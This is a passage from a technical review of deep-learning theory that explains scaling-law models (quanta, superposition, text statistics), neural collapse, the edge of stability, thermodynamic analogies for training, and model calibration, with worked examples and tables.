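*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from skills instead of directions. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of use follows a power law. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word appears about 1/k as often as the most common one.

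Let p_k be the fraction of tokens whose prediction depends on the k-th skill, and assume that each token depends on just one:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ

Here ζ is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Let the average loss on a token be b before the network learns the relevant skill and c afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has this loss:

L_n = c(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

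Since the fractions add up to 1, this equals

L_n = c + (b − c)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

For large n, an integral closely approximates the remaining sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so

L_n ≈ c + (b − c) n^−α / (αζ)

The loss above the floor c therefore falls as n^−α. The frequencies fall with exponent α + 1, but the loss falls with exponent α because it is a sum over all the skills the network still lacks. The same sum, taken over directions instead of skills, explains the result of Maloney and colleagues.

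If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. The k-th skill appears about D·p_k times in the data, so the last skill learned has D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

A numerical example shows why the curve looks smooth. Take α = 0.5 and let each skill save one nat on the tokens that depend on it:

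| Skills learned | Loss above the floor (nats) | Drop from the next skill (nats) | Drop as a share of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.0105 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.00038 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.000012 | 0.05% |

When the network learns the 101st skill, the loss on the tokens that depend on it drops at once by one nat. But only about one token in 2,650 depends on that skill, so the average loss over all tokens barely changes.

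Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which all the assumptions hold. It contains 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, the network has to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string is odd or even. In small networks, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The predicted exponents were only roughly right, even on this dataset. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45, partly because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

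The evidence from language is weaker. The loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083 as they grew, so the frequencies of the skills should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. That range fits any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes most published size exponents. On the puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. Barkeshli and colleagues later found that the 0.083 exponent nearly doubles when the fit includes a floor.

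The theory also predicts the data exponent from the size exponent, which gives another test. From Chinchilla's published size exponent of 0.34, it predicts a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data, they got 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, where the theory would predict 0.26. The larger assumption, that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces, also remains open. Michaud and colleagues say it is probably their riskiest assumption, because the loss on most tokens improves gradually as models grow.

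If the quantization model is right, the exponent depends on the data, because it is determined by how often predicting the text requires each skill. A more efficient architecture could fit a skill into fewer parameters, but this would change only the constant in front of the power law. The explanation could also apply to games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by the program AlphaZero, though this doesn't show that the program learns positions in order of frequency.

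### Crowded representations

A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors of a few thousand numbers. Each token gets its own direction, but there are too few perpendicular directions for all of them, so the directions overlap. This is called superposition.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects loss in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With strong decay, the network represented the most frequent features and dropped the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, which is the same kind of sum as in the quantization model. It followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

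When Liu and colleagues reversed the decay, so that training pushed each feature's vector toward a standard length, the network represented all the features with overlaps. The loss now came from interference, since reconstructing one feature also produced a little of every feature whose direction overlapped with it. For v directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)). With 50,000 directions, this minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000, so doubling the width roughly halves it. The overlaps of the most frequent features came close to this minimum, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several very different frequency distributions. The exponent depended on the frequencies again only when they were highly unequal.

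Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88. The largest models tested have thousands of times as many parameters as the one in which Michaud and colleagues looked for skills, so these results are the strongest evidence from large models for any of these theories.

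The variance argument of Bahri and colleagues also gives 1/width, although for networks that are much wider relative to their data than language models are, so an exponent near 1 alone does not point to superposition. The measured overlaps are more specific evidence. Wider models usually have more layers too, and the small network has no such layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at about the same rate. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width.

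On this account, the size exponent comes mainly from the geometry of the network. Changing the weight decay alone changed the exponent in the small network, but Liu and colleagues did not try this in a language model. Their theory also does not explain how loss falls with more data.

### An exponent calculated from text

A theory of loss would come closer to kinetic theory if someone could calculate the exponent from prior measurements of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues did this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) for models whose performance is limited only by the amount of data.

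One explanation uses two facts about text. First, the next token is easier to predict from more of the preceding text. The lowest loss that any model could reach with n preceding tokens falls toward a limit roughly as n^−γ. Second, tokens that are farther apart are less correlated. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^−κ.

A sample of D tokens gives each correlation a random error of about D^−1/2. A network can only learn from a correlation that stands out from this error, which requires n^−κ to be larger than D^−1/2. The greatest useful distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2κ)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above its limit is this distance raised to the power −γ:

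L − L_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that language models wrote, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers modeled on GPT-2 and LLaMA, two well-known families of language models, on different amounts of each text. Most of the GPT-2-style models had about 100 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. The table compares the predictions with the first eight points of each GPT-2-style learning curve:

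| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| κ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and reduce the gap between the loss and its limit by 35 percent. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. The curves for different context lengths nearly coincided after rescaling with γ and κ. The exception was the LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, whose curves coincided better with a κ of about 0.65 than with the measured 0.88.

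No constant in the prediction was fitted to the learning curves, which is an advance on the other theories. But the prediction still depends partly on neural networks. Counting every possible context is impractical, so the researchers estimated γ from how well trained models predicted text with different amounts of context. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ describes the text. The researchers also had to choose which range of data to fit. They estimated the WikiText value of γ from three points, and κ from distances of up to 32 tokens, because the correlations fall at a different rate at longer distances.

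A more serious concern is that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the measured exponents to the loss without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. The agreement may therefore hold only over the range tested. The useful distance was a few tens of tokens at the largest dataset sizes in the experiments, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

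### Data or network?

Several of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must have a power law for the loss to follow one. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 50,000 connections and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a random neighbor. The frequencies of the points and of the moves between them do not follow power laws. When two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, the loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve.

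The experiment shows that loss can fall as a power law without a power law in the data, but the one in language could still determine the exponents of language models. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponents depend on the data. They trained similar transformers on a series of artificial texts, each more like real language than the last. The size exponent was 0.98 for text that reproduced only how often one token follows another, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for both real text and text from a two-layer transformer. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

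Barkeshli and colleagues also found signs that the training method affects the size exponent. On real text, the exponent was about 0.35 with a standard way of setting the initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.50 with maximal update parameterization, which adjusts these settings so that wide and narrow networks learn features at a similar pace. With those exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters would remove 55 and 68 percent, respectively, of the loss that depends on size. They call the result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the comparison does not show which difference changed the exponent.

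They take their argument about optimizers further, though they did not test it. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good weights, even when they exist. With the best possible optimizer and settings for each size, small models might improve so much that the power law in size would disappear. The size exponent would then partly measure how well current training methods work on small models.

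Cagnetta and colleagues allow that the network may matter too. They suggest that many deep architectures form a universality class, the physicists' term for a group of materials that share the same exponents at a phase transition even though their other constants differ. The text would set the data exponent for every architecture in the class. Shallow networks would fall outside it because they learn too slowly from long contexts. Some architectures might do better than the class, as convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, already do on some artificial languages. However, the supporting learning curves come only from transformers. Even if the proposal is correct, a developer could get only the data exponent from measuring the text and would still need training runs to find the floor and the other constants.

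## What regularities hold inside a trained network?

The loss describes a network's output in a single number, but researchers have also found regularities in the activations and weights inside networks. Two of these regularities give exact values, without fitted constants, for the angles between the classes in an image classifier and for how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Some researchers also apply thermodynamics to training, with quantities that act as temperature, pressure and volume.

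### Neural collapse

The layers of an image classifier before the final one turn an image into a list of numbers, called the last-layer activations. The final layer has one weight vector for each class. It multiplies each vector by the activations to get a score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Developers often keep training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss keeps falling as the network assigns higher probabilities to the right answers.

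Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the activations during this late phase. They called the pattern neural collapse, and it has four properties:

- The activations of all training images in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the classes, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair of them forms the same angle, which is as large as possible.
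- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that the similarly named "model collapse" is a different phenomenon, in which generative models deteriorate when they train on model-generated data.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, C. Suppose the class means have length 1. Because they are measured from their own average, they add up to zero, and so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of C products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and C(C − 1) products of two different vectors, each equal to the cosine of their angle θ. Therefore

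C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, or cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

For three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The means could lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. For ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees, and for 1,000 classes it is 90.06 degrees.

Suppose a new image has the activations (0.3, 0.5). Their dot products with the three class means are 0.30, 0.28 and −0.58, so the network assigns the image to the class with the highest score, whose mean is (1, 0). The distances to the means are 0.86, 0.88 and 1.58, so that mean is also the nearest. The highest score and the shortest distance always give the same class when the means have equal lengths. Papyan and colleagues proved more generally that if the activations have fully collapsed onto equally spaced means, and the final layer is the best one for those activations, then its weight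 vectors must be parallel to the means and the network must assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), seven image datasets and a range of learning rates. They examined the most accurate network for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. As training continued, the spread of last-layer activations within each class shrank relative to the distances between the class means. Measured from the average of all the classes, the class means became more equal in length, and the cosines of the angles between them approached −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. These changes continued long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images.

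Over the same period, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, one of which was DenseNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it went from 65.0 to 62.4 percent. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Papyan and colleagues regard these improvements as benefits of the collapse. But the experiments did not separate the collapse from the extra training, so the training may have produced both the collapse and the improvements.

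### Why the activations collapse

Theorists have explained neural collapse with the unconstrained-features model, which leaves out every layer except the last. In this model, training can set each image's activations directly, as if the earlier layers could send any image to any point. The only limits are penalties on the lengths of the activations and of the final layer's weights.

One version of the proof supposes that two images of the same class have different activations. For a given final layer, the loss is a convex function of the activations, so the loss at the midpoint between them is no higher than the average of the two images' losses. The length penalty at the midpoint is strictly lower than the average of their penalties. Moving both images' activations to the midpoint therefore lowers the total, so at the minimum all images of a class have the same activations.

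The rest of the proof uses margins, where a margin is the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one. The loss on an image is the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of e^(−margin) over the wrong classes. This function is convex too, so for a given average margin the loss is lowest when the margins are equal. For given total lengths of weights and activations, the average margin is largest when each weight vector is parallel to its class mean and the means add up to zero. Together, these conditions imply that the means have equal lengths and that the angle between every two means is the same.

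For example, suppose three class means have length 1, and each class's weight vector is parallel to its mean and has length 5. If the means are 120 degrees apart, every margin is 7.5 and the average loss is 0.0011 nats. If two of the means are instead 90 degrees apart and the third is 135 degrees from both, the average loss is 0.0047 nats, more than four times as high, because moving two classes closer together adds more loss than the wider angles remove.

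The images do not appear in this proof, which explains why the same geometry forms on digits, clothes and animals. For the same reason, the proof cannot show that real layers can move the activations to the right places. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly closed this gap by proving that, for ResNets and transformers with weight penalties, the solutions with the lowest loss come closer to full collapse as the networks get deeper. Their theorem does not guarantee that training finds these solutions.

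### Where the pattern breaks down

Neural collapse describes a network's activations on its training images. Hui and colleagues, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), found that the activations of test images did not collapse in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Full collapse on test images would require perfect accuracy, because an image whose activations exactly match its class mean is always classified correctly. Hui and colleagues also found several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones, including some that involved transfer learning, in which developers reuse a trained network for another task.

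The symmetry also depends on balanced classes. All the datasets in the original experiments had equal numbers of images per class, in some cases because Papyan's team had left images out. Fang and colleagues (2021) analyzed a simplified model in which some classes have many more examples than others. In this model the angles become unequal, and beyond a certain imbalance the weight vectors of all the rare classes point in the same direction, so the final layer can no longer tell those classes apart.

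Language models meet almost none of the conditions. Predicting the next token is a classification task in which each token is a class, but some tokens are far more common than others. The same words can also have several possible continuations, so the training error cannot reach zero. C equally spaced class means need at least C − 1 dimensions, and a language model has far more tokens than dimensions. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, nevertheless found that language models trained on simple stories came closer to some of the properties as model size and training time increased, and that models closer to these properties tended to have lower loss on new text.

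When there are too few dimensions for equal spacing, the closest substitute is the arrangement in the superposition theory of scaling, where v directions overlap as little as possible in m dimensions. In that theory, the minimum for the largest squared overlap is (v − m)/(m(v − 1)). If m is v − 1, just enough for equal spacing, this minimum equals 1/(v − 1)², the square of the cosine in neural collapse, so the two patterns are cases of the same geometry.

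Neural collapse resembles an equation of state in that it gives the angle from the number of classes with no fitted constant. But an equation of state also covers intermediate conditions, while the formula for collapse describes only the end point. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. The formula does not predict how far collapse will have progressed after a given amount of training.

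Networks approaching a similar end point can also differ widely in how well they work. The 21 networks that Papyan and colleagues studied were all approaching the same kind of geometry, but their final test accuracies ranged from 50.1 percent for VGG on ImageNet to 99.7 percent for ResNet on handwritten digits.

### The edge of stability

The second exact value concerns the weights during training. If the learning rate η is too high, the steps of gradient descent are too long and the weights overshoot. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, L(x) = ½Sx², the limit can be calculated. Here x is a weight's distance from its best value and S is the curvature of the bowl. The slope at x is Sx, so one step gives

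x_new = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηS. The weight converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so S must be less than 2/η. With a curvature of 20, the learning rate has to stay below 0.1. At 0.09 the factor is −0.8, and the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer each time, going from 1 to −0.8 to 0.64. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far away as it started.

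The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction in which the weights change. The sharpness is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Theorists usually assumed that successful training keeps the sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found otherwise. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses the entire training set at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at that value or just above it. In a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to 200 and leveled off. The loss then went up and down over short periods but continued to fall over longer ones. They named this condition the edge of stability.

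They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on small photographs, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in standard versions of VGG and ResNet. Avoiding it would make training slow. When they trained one VGG network in extremely small steps, its sharpness climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would therefore take a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

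Cohen and colleagues also tested the rule by lowering the learning rate partway through training. They trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness settled near 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and leveled off near 300. In other runs they added momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step into the next. For the most common form of momentum, the threshold calculated for a bowl-shaped loss is (2 + 2β)/η. The sharpness rose to this new threshold and stayed there.

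The rule does not apply to most practical training, because developers normally use stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. With small batches, the sharpness does not always settle, and when it does, nobody can calculate its value from the learning rate and batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches still tend to lower the sharpness. Even with full batches, very wide or shallow networks may never reach the threshold, and with cross-entropy loss the sharpness often drops near the end of training.

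### Predicting the path of training

The calculation for a fixed bowl gives the threshold but predicts that weights beyond it will fly apart. In a network something brings them back. Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 what it is, and a loss with two weights is enough to show the idea:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½S(y)x²

This loss has the shape of a valley. The weight y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the middle, c(y) is the height of the floor and S(y) is the curvature of the walls. The slope along the valley is c′(y) + ½S′(y)x², where the primes mark rates of change with y. On the valley floor, x is zero, so only the floor's slope c′(y) remains. When the weights bounce between the walls, x² is positive, and the second term pushes them toward parts of the valley with gentler walls.

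The result is a feedback loop. When the sharpness rises above 2/η, the bounces grow and push the weights toward lower sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the bounces shrink and the sharpness starts to rise again.

In a real network the weights can bounce in several directions at once, and the details are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predicted only the average path, which they call the central flow. For one bouncing direction, the weights w move as follows:

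dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here t counts training steps, ∇L and ∇S are the directions in which the loss and the sharpness rise fastest, and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Without the σ² term, the weights would follow the loss downhill. Cohen and colleagues calculated σ² rather than fitting it to data. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays at 2/η, and only one value of σ² makes the push toward lower sharpness exactly cancel the rise that would otherwise occur.

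Cohen and colleagues tested the method on six small networks of different kinds, including a transformer, trained on either small photographs or an artificial sorting task. In many runs, the predicted path, called the central flow, stayed close to the average position of the real weights. The method also predicted the size of the bounces and the smoothed loss curve. When the weights bounce along a single direction, the average loss is higher than the loss on the central flow by σ²/η, where σ² is the variance of the bounces and η is the learning rate. They also derived similar flows for two adaptive optimizers, which adjust their own step sizes. One was RMSProp, which is the widely used optimizer Adam without momentum.

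The predictions became less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with components such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They were usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues have not extended the method to random batches or momentum, and their derivation is informal. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues had already rigorously explained why training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η for one simple function, in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022).

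Like Clausius's account of gases, the central flow explains a rule that people could already use. Using the threshold requires only the learning rate, but computing the central flow requires the network, its data and repeated calculations of how the sharpness changes with every weight. This takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could only do it for small networks. The explanation is incomplete, because nobody yet knows why the sharpness tends to rise.

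### Learning rate and batch size as a temperature

With random batches, the gradient varies from one step to the next, and the weights never come completely to rest. Many theorists treat this movement as heat. In the bowl-shaped loss, suppose random noise with variance s² is added to the slope at every step. The weight's average squared distance from the bottom, v, settles when each step removes as much as it adds:

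v = (1 − ηS)²v + η²s²

Solving this gives v = ηs²/(S(2 − ηS)). When the curvature S is far below 2/η, v is close to ηs²/(2S), and the average additional loss, ½Sv, is close to ηs²/4. S cancels out, so steep and shallow directions each add about the same amount to the loss. This is similar to equipartition in physics, where a vibrating atom at a given temperature has the same average energy whether the spring that holds it is stiff or soft.

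With a batch of B independent examples, the noise variance is proportional to 1/B. The additional loss is therefore proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate, and this ratio acts as the temperature. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the ratio unchanged.

The formula's value for v also grows without limit as S approaches 2/η, where the edge of stability begins. The comparison with heat fails there. Full-batch training has no random noise, so its temperature is zero and the weights should come to rest. The networks at the edge of stability kept bouncing anyway, so noise cannot account for all of the movement.

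### Testing the gas law for weights

The exact gas law for scale-invariant networks, pV = RT, follows from a simple balance. Changing the length of such a network's weight vector does not change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to that vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step along the gradient makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. At a constant learning rate η, the length r settles at

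r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, d is the number of weights and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise per weight. A learning rate 16 times as high doubles the length.

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* turns this formula into the gas law by treating λ as the pressure, r²/2 as the volume and √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))) as the temperature. The batch size affects the temperature only through the noise. The weight decay λ appears in both the pressure and the temperature, so raising it at a constant learning rate raises both, unless the noise falls enough to keep the temperature from rising.

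The researchers tested the theory on a ResNet with 43,692 weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The length r closely followed the formula except when learning rate and weight decay were both high. They describe this as mainly a sanity check, because the formula follows from the equations of training without any thermodynamics.

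A more demanding test used entropy, a measure of how widely the weights scatter after r has settled. In thermodynamics, Maxwell relations connect changes in entropy to changes in pressure, volume and temperature. Here, the Maxwell relation implies that the rate at which entropy rises with the logarithm of the learning rate and the rate at which it rises with the logarithm of the weight decay should differ by (d − 1)/2, or about 21,800 for this network. The measured difference agreed to within about 3 percent. This is better evidence than the match in r, because the entropy was not used to define the pressure or the volume. The measurement is still indirect, because the researchers estimated the entropy from 1,000 snapshots of the weights, smoothed the results, and assumed that the error was about the same at every setting.

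The theory also assumes constant gradient noise, but the noise changed with the learning rate and weight decay, so the researchers had to measure it in each run before they could calculate the temperature. At high weight decay, the temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose. The researchers suggest adding a correction factor, as physicists do for real gases. Nobody has a formula for it yet, so it would also have to be measured.

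### Thermodynamics in a language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied thermodynamics to language models in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They assume that the loss is shaped like a valley with a river along its floor, described by the same two-weight formula that explains the edge of stability. The weights bounce quickly between the valley's steep walls and drift slowly down the river. The loss is then the height of the river plus a "thermal" part from the bouncing, which should be proportional to the learning rate. The learning rate serves as the temperature.

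To test this, they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps. They kept the learning rate at 0.0006 for most of the run and lowered it to a different final value, η_min, over the last 1,000 steps. For the higher final values, the loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

According to this line, lowering the final learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 reduces the loss by 0.055 nats. The line fails at lower rates. The loss was lowest at about 0.00005 and rose again below that. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to cooling that was too fast for the bouncing to die down.

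They calculated from the slope of 110 that about 5 million directions, or 4 percent of the total, are steep. This number is derived from the theory and can't be used to test it, because nobody has counted the steep directions in another way.

A second experiment concerns path independence, which scaling laws lack in the middle of training. Liu and colleagues trained the model at three different learning rates, brought every run to the same final rate, and compared runs whose learning rates, summed over all steps, were equal. The losses were nearly equal, though slightly lower for the smaller learning rates. The sum and the final rate therefore largely determined the loss, whatever the schedule. The sum depends on the run's history, so it is not a true state variable. In this theory, it is a proxy for the position along the river, which nobody can measure directly.

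The evidence comes from the early training of one small model. The theory also treats the river as straight and leaves out momentum and weight decay. Its temperature is proportional to the learning rate, while the gas law's temperature, for training at a constant learning rate and noise level, grows with the square root of the learning rate. A thermometer measures the temperature of a gas without any theory of molecules. Networks have no equivalent instrument, and each theory defines temperature in its own way.

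### How these relations do on the five tests

| | Angles in neural collapse | Sharpness of 2/η | Gas law for weights | Loss and final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Number of classes is enough at the end point | Learning rate and momentum are enough at the edge | Only if the noise is measured | Also needs the total of the learning rates |
| Path independence | Only at the end point | Yes, at the edge | Assumed after r settles | Approximate, in one model |
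| Transfer of constants | No constants to fit | No constants to fit | Noise needs a new measurement in each run | Not tested |
| Stated domain | Training images, balanced classes, near-zero loss | Full-batch training, with known exceptions | Scale-invariant networks, moderate settings | Higher final learning rates |
| Prediction under intervention | Holds across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

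Of the regularities found in trained networks, the edge of stability best fits the description of a phenomenological law. Simon and colleagues list it beside neural scaling laws in their table of simple empirical laws. Within its domain, it is closer to an equation of state than scaling laws are, because it doesn't have to be refitted for each training recipe. However, that domain excludes training on random batches, which is the method developers use. Simon and colleagues want any theory of deep learning to be explicit about where it breaks down, and the edge of stability largely meets that standard.

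All four relations describe the condition of a network or its average loss, not what the network does with a particular input. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, then trains another with the two labels swapped. Swapping the labels only swaps the two outputs of the final layer, so with matching starting weights, both networks have the same angles, sharpness, weight length and loss at every step. But they assign opposite labels to every photograph.

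## Is calibration a stable property of trained models?

Calibration is agreement between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right. It is not a stable property of neural networks in general. In 2017, larger image classifiers were more overconfident, but by 2022, larger language models were better calibrated. The same model can also be well calibrated after pretraining and overconfident after post-training. Models that minimize log loss on plenty of data tend to be calibrated on data of that kind. This narrower pattern has held up better, and theorists can largely explain it.

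### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Likewise, a model is calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the answers to which it assigns that probability are right. Researchers usually summarize the departures from this as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

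ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 5/20 × 0.20 + 10/20 × 0 + 5/20 × 0.30 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

This result depends on the bins. With all 20 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.775 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE is only 2.5 percent, because the underconfident answers offset the overconfident ones. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If the model gave all 20 answers a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average of (confidence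 − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To get a low Brier score, a model must both be calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones.

### A trend that reversed

Researchers found in 2005 that small neural networks were well calibrated, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of their day were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the five-layer LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85 percent, while a more accurate ResNet with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53 percent. Calibration got worse when they made a ResNet deeper or wider, or reduced the weight decay. They attributed this to the late phase of training, when the training loss keeps falling mainly because the network becomes more confident. In one run, the error rate on test images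 fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss on the same images rose.

One of the paper's own results was evidence against a law that a reader in 2017 could have inferred, that calibration declines as networks become larger and more accurate. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. This leaves the top class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but a T above 1 lowers the confidence. With T fitted on held-out images, the ResNet's ECE fell to 1.26 percent, compared with 2.02 percent for LeNet after the same treatment.

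In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested the trend on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE. But at the same accuracy, Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images, were better calibrated than a family of ResNets, and changing the size of the ResNets could not close the gap. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For one ResNet, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85 percent with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered images, larger models were instead better calibrated.

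*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four pretrained language models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest models were well calibrated on questions from many fields. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

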